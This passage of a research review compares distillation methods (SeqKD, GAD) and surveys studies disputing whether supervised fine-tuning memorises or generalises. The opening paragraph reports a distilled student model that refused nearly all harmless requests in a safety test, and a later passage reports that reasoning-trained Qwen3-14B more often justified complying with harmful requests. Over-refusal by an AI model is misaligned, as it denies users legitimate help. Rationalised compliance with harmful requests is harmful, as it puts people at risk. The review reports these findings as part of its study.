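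Scoring whole answers, as GAD does, can bias the student. Strauss and colleagues show that the usual sequence-level form of on-policy distillation favours early tokens that lead to text on which student and teacher already agree. In their experiment, a small Qwen3 student learned to refuse nearly all the harmless requests in a safety test, though its teacher refused only 17.5% of them. GAD has the same objective if its discriminator is ideal, so it might have the same bias.

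The failure to learn the marker suggests another reason for the GAD student's lower overlap. On-policy training can reward a phrase only after the student has written it. Zhang and colleagues show that, in the method they studied, one update changes a sampled token's probability $p$ by an amount roughly proportional to $p(1-p)^2$. For the same difference between teacher and student in log-probability, a probability of 0.3 changes about 150 times as much as a probability of 0.001. In GAD, a phrase that the student uses in one answer in 1,000 will appear in fewer than 1% of its groups of eight. SeqKD avoids this problem because it applies an almost full-strength update every time the teacher uses the phrase.

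The SeqKD student could therefore have the higher overlap because SeqKD teaches unfamiliar phrases better than GAD does. That would explain the gap in the figure without overfitting, but the GAD student's better answers would need a separate explanation.

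## The wider dispute over whether fine-tuning memorises

Ye and colleagues support their claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises local wording by citing Wu and colleagues, as well as *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). The latter's title has become a slogan. Several later papers dispute that slogan, and most of the disagreement is about the training data.

### A card game and a walk through a city

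Chu and colleagues used two tasks with rules they could change. In one, a card game, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their values, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt includes the current rule in both cases. If the cards are a jack, a queen, a three and an ace, 10 + 10 + 3 + 1 is a solution under the training rule but not under the test rule, where a correct answer is 12 × 3 − 11 − 1.

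In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It trains with compass directions such as "northeast" but must use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

All the models started as Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and had some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. From there, the team continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation. The table shows results under the changed rule, as the share of card problems solved and the share of navigation steps that were right.

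| Task | Starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The pattern was the same when the images changed but the rules did not. Training only on black cards lowered accuracy on red cards from 23.6% to 13.7% with SFT, but raised it from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning.

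SFT's performance on navigation collapsed, but reinforcement learning's gains on the card game were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. The score under the new rule rose by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round.

Reinforcement learning also needed SFT. Every run on the card game failed without it, because the model's long, rambling answers contained nothing the checker could reward. GAD starts with fine-tuning too.

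### How far the citation carries

In a footnote, Chu and colleagues define memorisation as producing "near-exact copies of training examples", but their tests measure whether a model fails when a rule changes, not whether it produces copies. A model that still counts a queen as 10 after the rule changes may write an expression that appears nowhere in its training data. It has applied a learned rule where it no longer holds, which is quite different from repeating a teacher's phrases.

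N-gram overlap is a poor way to detect this fault. If the right instruction is "turn left and walk ahead" and the model writes "turn north and walk ahead", the two share four of five words, so the single-word F1 is 0.8 even though the model's instruction is useless. A student could also use all its teacher's most common phrases and still adapt perfectly to a new rule.

The test conditions differ too. Ye and colleagues measured overlap on prompts from the same collection as the training prompts, and changed no rules. The citation better fits their finding that the Qwen students of GPT-5-Chat gained little on the three less familiar prompt sets. Even there the shift was mild, since new ordinary questions don't contradict the training data.

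One remark by Chu and colleagues comes close to the claim about local wording. On the image version of the card game, SFT did poorly even under the training rule, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix it. They suggest that SFT "locally overfits to reasoning tokens" and neglects the tokens that identify the cards, perhaps because reasoning tokens are more numerous, but they don't test this hypothesis.

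### Models that ignored the rule

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained the models with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then replaced these with numbers or letters in some test prompts. After SFT on answers alone, both models scored zero with the new commands.

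Lin and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to ignore the rule, since a model can ignore a sentence that is identical in every training prompt without doing worse in training. They tested this with a "fake" version of each task, in which the prompt contains the new rule but the program scores answers by the old one. A model should do well on this version only if it ignores the new rule. Llama solved 90% of the fake Sokoban puzzles, compared with 92% of the ordinary ones, and 68% of the fake card problems, compared with 71% of the ordinary ones. Qwen behaved the same way on Sokoban but solved only 1% of the fake card problems.

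They then tried two remedies. The first varied the rule during training, for example by assigning random words to the four directions in each Sokoban prompt. The second used worked reasoning as training data instead of bare answers. The team trained a Qwen3-8B model on the task with reinforcement learning, had it write the reasoning, and kept only correct solutions, so this second remedy is a filtered form of SeqKD. The table shows success rates for the Llama student.

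| Training | Sokoban, usual commands | Sokoban, numbers | Cards, faces = 10 | Cards, faces = 5 | Cards, faces = 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 92% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 91% | 91% | 82% | 64% | 6% |
| SFT on reasoning | 99% | 43% | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 99% | 95% | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 43% | 28% | 92% | 87% | 76% |

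The last column uses the changed rule from the original paper. Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported, but on this rule varied prompts alone raised the score only from 0% to 6%, whereas training on reasoning fixed the failure. Varied prompts probably helped so little because the training problems contained no numbers above 10.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning on Sokoban solved only 43% of puzzles even with the usual commands, so it was a weak baseline. The team also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

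The result shows that training with the ordinary cross-entropy loss can pass on a skill that still works when the rule changes. A defender of the slogan could correctly point out that the SFT students learned from a teacher trained with reinforcement learning, but the purpose of distillation is to pass on what a teacher has learned.

The explanation based on unvarying prompts probably doesn't apply to the SeqKD students of GPT-5-Chat, because their prompts came from real conversations and had no single template for the students to ignore.

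### Longer training, with the reasoning left in

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, studied transfer from mathematics to other subjects. Qwen3-32B wrote long reasoning and a solution for each of 20,480 problems, and the team kept only solutions with correct answers, so this too is filtered SeqKD. After one epoch, Qwen3-14B had improved greatly at mathematics, but its gains elsewhere were small and some scores had fallen. Earlier researchers had taken this pattern as evidence that SFT doesn't generalise.

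The team kept training for eight epochs. Several scores outside mathematics dropped at first, then rose above their starting levels. The table compares final results for different training texts. All rows except the first and last use the same problems.

| Training text | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
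| Teacher's reasoning and solutions | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Teacher's solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Teacher's reasoning on an arithmetic game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Fine-tuning on the human-written solutions, which were short and sometimes skipped steps, lowered all four scores, while fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions to the same problems raised them. In this experiment, distillation led to better generalisation than fine-tuning on human text.

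The arithmetic game resembles the card game and teaches almost no mathematics beyond basic arithmetic. Training on it still helped with programming and science, probably because the model learned to try something, check it, and go back if it fails.

These results also bear on whether the SeqKD student overfitted by training on the same teacher answers three times. Ren and colleagues held the number of updates and the batch size fixed, and found that a model trained on about 2,500 examples eight times scored 59.9% on the science test, while one trained on 20,480 examples once scored 46.8%. They saw clear overfitting only when they trained for 16 epochs with a high learning rate that never declined. Three passes alone are therefore no reason to suspect overfitting, although a student might overfit sooner to short chat answers, which are easier to fit than long reasoning.

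The student's size mattered greatly. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed very long. Ren and colleagues suggest that weak students copy the look of reasoning without the method. This is the finding in these replies most favourable to Ye and colleagues, but it concerns a far smaller model than the one in their overlap figure.

Training on reasoning also made the 14-billion-parameter model more likely to justify complying with harmful requests. In tests by Ren and colleagues, 67% of its responses to such requests contained several justifications, such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31% after training on solutions only and 6% before training. The training set consisted of mathematics problems, so the model had generalised a habit much too widely, which is nearly the opposite of memorising.

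Ren and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the same problems with the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation.

### Whose solutions, and how many

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the usual comparison gives reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) unequal amounts of text. In their setup, reinforcement learning produces eight attempts at each problem, while SFT typically uses one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve sets of other tasks, including science, planning and Chinese examinations.

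The solutions for SFT came from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and from Qwen2.5-7B itself after reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores on the twelve sets. The untrained model scored 33.8, and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 43.8.

| Source of the solutions | One correct solution per problem | Eight attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
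| Same model after reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The best mixture took 30% of its text from the larger model in the smaller dataset and 10% in the bigger one. The bigger dataset matched the total number of attempts in reinforcement learning, and about 70% of those attempts ended in a wrong answer. The wrong attempts seem to have done little harm, probably because most of their steps were right. When the team replaced about 10,000 of them with correct solutions, the score only moved from 43.7 to 43.4.

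With equal numbers of attempts, SFT therefore generalised as well as reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues say SFT did better, but its lead was only 0.6 points, each score has a standard error of about 0.4, and they trained each model only once. With Qwen3-8B, the best mixture led by 0.1 points.

This doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because it was needed to produce the best training text. It also doesn't fully vindicate SeqKD. Hou and colleagues prefer to call their method SFT because they select the solutions carefully, but training on a larger model's text is ordinary SeqKD. The student trained this way still trailed reinforcement learning by 7 points with eight attempts per problem. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 2.8 points.

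Much of the gap may have little to do with reasoning. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The student trained on one solution per problem from the larger model scored 1.1%, probably because most of its answers were cut off or in a format the scoring program couldn't read. Without MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, that student averages 41.7, compared with 44.5 for the best mixture and 44.7 for reinforcement learning. If a formatting habit caused the low scores, then learning a local pattern did hurt the student's performance, but Hou and colleagues don't examine the cause.

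They attribute the benefit of more data to the rarer solution methods it includes. A language model labelled the methods in each solution, and found 101 methods with one attempt per problem and 132 with eight. To test the explanation, they trained a student only on solutions that used common methods. On MMLU-Pro, that student used a rare method in 40 correct answers, compared with 108 for a student trained on the full range.

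They also found that eight different attempts at each problem worked better than fewer attempts repeated to the same total. This need not contradict Ren and colleagues, who got better results from repetition, because they compared repeated problems with new ones, whereas in this test the student saw every problem eight times either way. Both results would follow if students benefit from returning to a problem, and benefit more when the solution is different each time.

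*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the difference to data. It studies models that handle images and proposes filtering the SFT examples. As Hou and colleagues summarise it, the paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning implicitly favours problems of medium difficulty. GRPO does this because, if all eight attempts at a problem succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that problem.

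### What decides the result

In all these experiments, models trained with the same SFT loss sometimes generalised and sometimes didn't, so the loss alone can't explain the failures. The outcome also depended on whether the prompts varied, whether the answers included reasoning, how long training lasted, how capable the student was, how many different solutions it saw, and who wrote those solutions. Yu and colleagues report that solutions reworded by a language model, even when they contain errors, can be better training text than human-written ones.

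The SeqKD students of GPT-5-Chat met only some of these standards. They had varied prompts, a strong teacher and several passes through the data, and most of them were reasonably capable. But they saw one answer per prompt, without reasoning, from a model of another family. A developer could add more answers per prompt and include reasoning while still using SeqKD, so it is premature to blame supervised fine-tuning in general. Yu and colleagues nevertheless list "severe overfitting" and limited generalisation among the intrinsic limitations of standard SFT.

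### The complaint of 2023

An older criticism of distillation is that students copy a teacher's style but not its ability. In early 2023, developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim by training GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

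Crowd workers compared the best student with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the student's answers as equal or better. But the students did no better than before imitation, and sometimes worse, on tests of factual knowledge, general knowledge and programming. More imitation data didn't help, while a larger starting model did. In one example, the student explained a machine learning algorithm with the same layout as ChatGPT (an overview, a list and a summary) but got the content completely wrong.

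Imitating a single task worked much better. After a student trained on 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated, its accuracy on such questions rose quickly towards ChatGPT's.

This criticism supports Ye and colleagues less than it seems to. In 2023, copying a teacher's style raised students' ratings without improving their ability. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the SeqKD student copied more of the teacher's wording but got the lower rating. If a familiar style had swayed GPT-4o's ratings as much as it swayed those of the 2023 raters, the SeqKD student should have got the higher rating.

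Distillation from reasoning has since shown that imitation can transfer a lot of ability, at least in mathematics. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, training on finished solutions raised the competition score from 14.7% to 17.0%, and including the reasoning with the same solutions raised it to 66.0%. Gudibande and colleagues' emphasis on the starting model has held up well, given how little the 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from the same text. Ye and colleagues' students imitated finished answers, as the students of 2023 did, but they started from far better models.

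### Copying how much a teacher thinks

A newer version of the complaint concerns the length of reasoning. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared how many tokens models use on a problem with how long people take to solve it. They tested 14 models, including DeepSeek-R1, six students distilled from it, and six instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families.

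The average correlation between reasoning length and human response time was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.34 for the students. The students used about as many tokens as R1 overall, but concentrated them less on the problems that people find hard. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students mimic the length of R1's reasoning but not its tendency to reason longer when a problem needs it.

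The students still averaged higher accuracy than the instruction-tuned models, 90.0% against 85.7%, so "superficial" is a harsh word for what they learned. Many of the problems were also so easy that several models got all of them right, and extra reasoning on such problems has little to do with difficulty.

Hu and colleagues also report that distillation multiplied the number of tokens per correct answer by about 2.44 "regardless of problem complexity". Their regression appears to use one average per model. If so, it can't show that the multiplier is the same for easy and hard problems. They also argue that human-like effort comes from reinforcement learning and is lost in imitation. But the instruction-tuned models had a correlation of 0.53 without R1's kind of training, and R1 is much larger than any of its students, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

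### What each critique measured

The word "memorise", or something close to it, covers at least six different faults in this literature.

| Critique | Alleged fault | Measurement | Bearing on n-gram overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Copying the teacher's local wording | N-gram F1 on new prompts | Direct, but for one pair of students |
| Chu and colleagues | Applying an old rule after it has changed | Accuracy with new rules or images | Almost none, since wrong answers can have high or low overlap |
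| Wu and colleagues | Overfitting to rare exact matches | Accuracy on new problems, and token probabilities | Indirect, as a reason why students might learn style quickly |
| Gudibande and colleagues | Copying style without ability | Ratings compared with test scores | Indirect, since a shared style should raise overlap |
| Hu and colleagues | Copying the amount of reasoning but not its allocation | Correlation of length with human response time | Only through answer length |
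| Studies of verbatim memorisation | Reciting training texts | Exact continuation of a training text | Strong on training prompts, weak on new ones |

No published experiment seems to have measured both n-gram overlap and adaptation to a changed rule in the same students. Lin and colleagues' Llama models would suit such a test. The two trained on reasoning both solved 99% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, but when the commands were numbers, the one trained with varied rules solved 95% and the other solved 43%. If both students' reasoning overlapped equally with their teacher's on the ordinary puzzles, overlap would not predict the fault that Chu and colleagues described. If the less adaptable student's reasoning overlapped more, their paper would support Ye and colleagues' reading much better than it does now.
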